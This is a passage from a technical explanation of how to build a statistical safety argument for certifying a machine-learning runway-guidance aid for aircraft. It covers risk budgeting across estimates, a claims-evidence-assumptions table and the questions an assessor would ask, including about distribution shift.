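To estimate the share of untested conditions, the applicant first fixes the list of tested conditions, then counts how many approaches in a new set of records fall outside it. This takes far fewer records than the distribution-free bound used earlier with the Good-Turing estimate, which would require more than 3.7 million for the same limit. The new records need only the conditions of each approach, not images or labels.

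Dividing the allowed risk unequally can save expensive tests. If the applicant allows a risk of 0.5% for each of the two ODD estimates and 2% for each of the others, the number of test approaches falls from 4,380 to about 3,910, but testing the monitor then takes about 265 deliberate departures instead of 217. The applicant has to choose the division before seeing the results, for the same reason that sample sizes have to be fixed in advance.

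### Claims, evidence and assumptions

A safety argument sets out each claim with its evidence and the assumptions that connect them. Engineers often draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, as researchers did for an earlier safety net for ACAS Xu. The table gives the main links for the runway system. If its assumptions hold, the proof in the last row replaces a fifth estimate and adds nothing to the 0.42%.

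| Claim | Evidence | Main assumptions | Questions for the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of approaches leave the ODD | Flight records | Future customers fly in similar conditions | Where and in which seasons did these flights take place? |
| The monitor misses at most 2% of departures | Deliberate departures | They resemble real ones, and the sensors are equally accurate | Which ODD conditions can the aircraft not measure? |
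| At most 0.3% of approaches meet untested conditions | New flight records | The recorded parameters include everything that affects the model | Could wet tarmac or worn markings matter? |
| The model fails on at most 0.1% of approaches in tested conditions | Labelled test approaches | The labels are correct, the approaches are independent, and their proportions match use | How many models did the applicant test, and how large a mismatch could the checks have missed? |
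| Correct runway positions always produce correct guidance | Proof about the conventional guidance software | The proof applies to the installed version | Has anyone checked the proof with another tool? |

A total variation distance of only 0.01 between the proportions in testing and in use could add more than twice the entire bound. If the applicant cannot rule out such a mismatch, the mismatch needs its own term in the sum and its own share of the 5% risk.

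An assessor also has to check the step from the individual claims to the total. The cases must cover every approach, including those that begin outside the ODD. "Failure" must mean the same thing in each row, because a rate per image cannot be added to a rate per approach. All the evidence must concern the same version of the model.

How much evidence an authority requires depends on the consequences of failure. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a Collins function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, who remain free to ignore them. Collins gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its ODD, the training data and the training process. The FAA approved this approach as a means of compliance at level D. A landing aid whose failures could be hazardous needs a stricter argument.

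Several assumptions can fail at once. If a new customer operates in a hazier region, more approaches may leave the ODD, more may meet untested conditions, and the mix of conditions in the test data may no longer match the mix in operation. The 95% confidence does not cover such a change, so the applicant has to recalculate every affected term with records from the new region.
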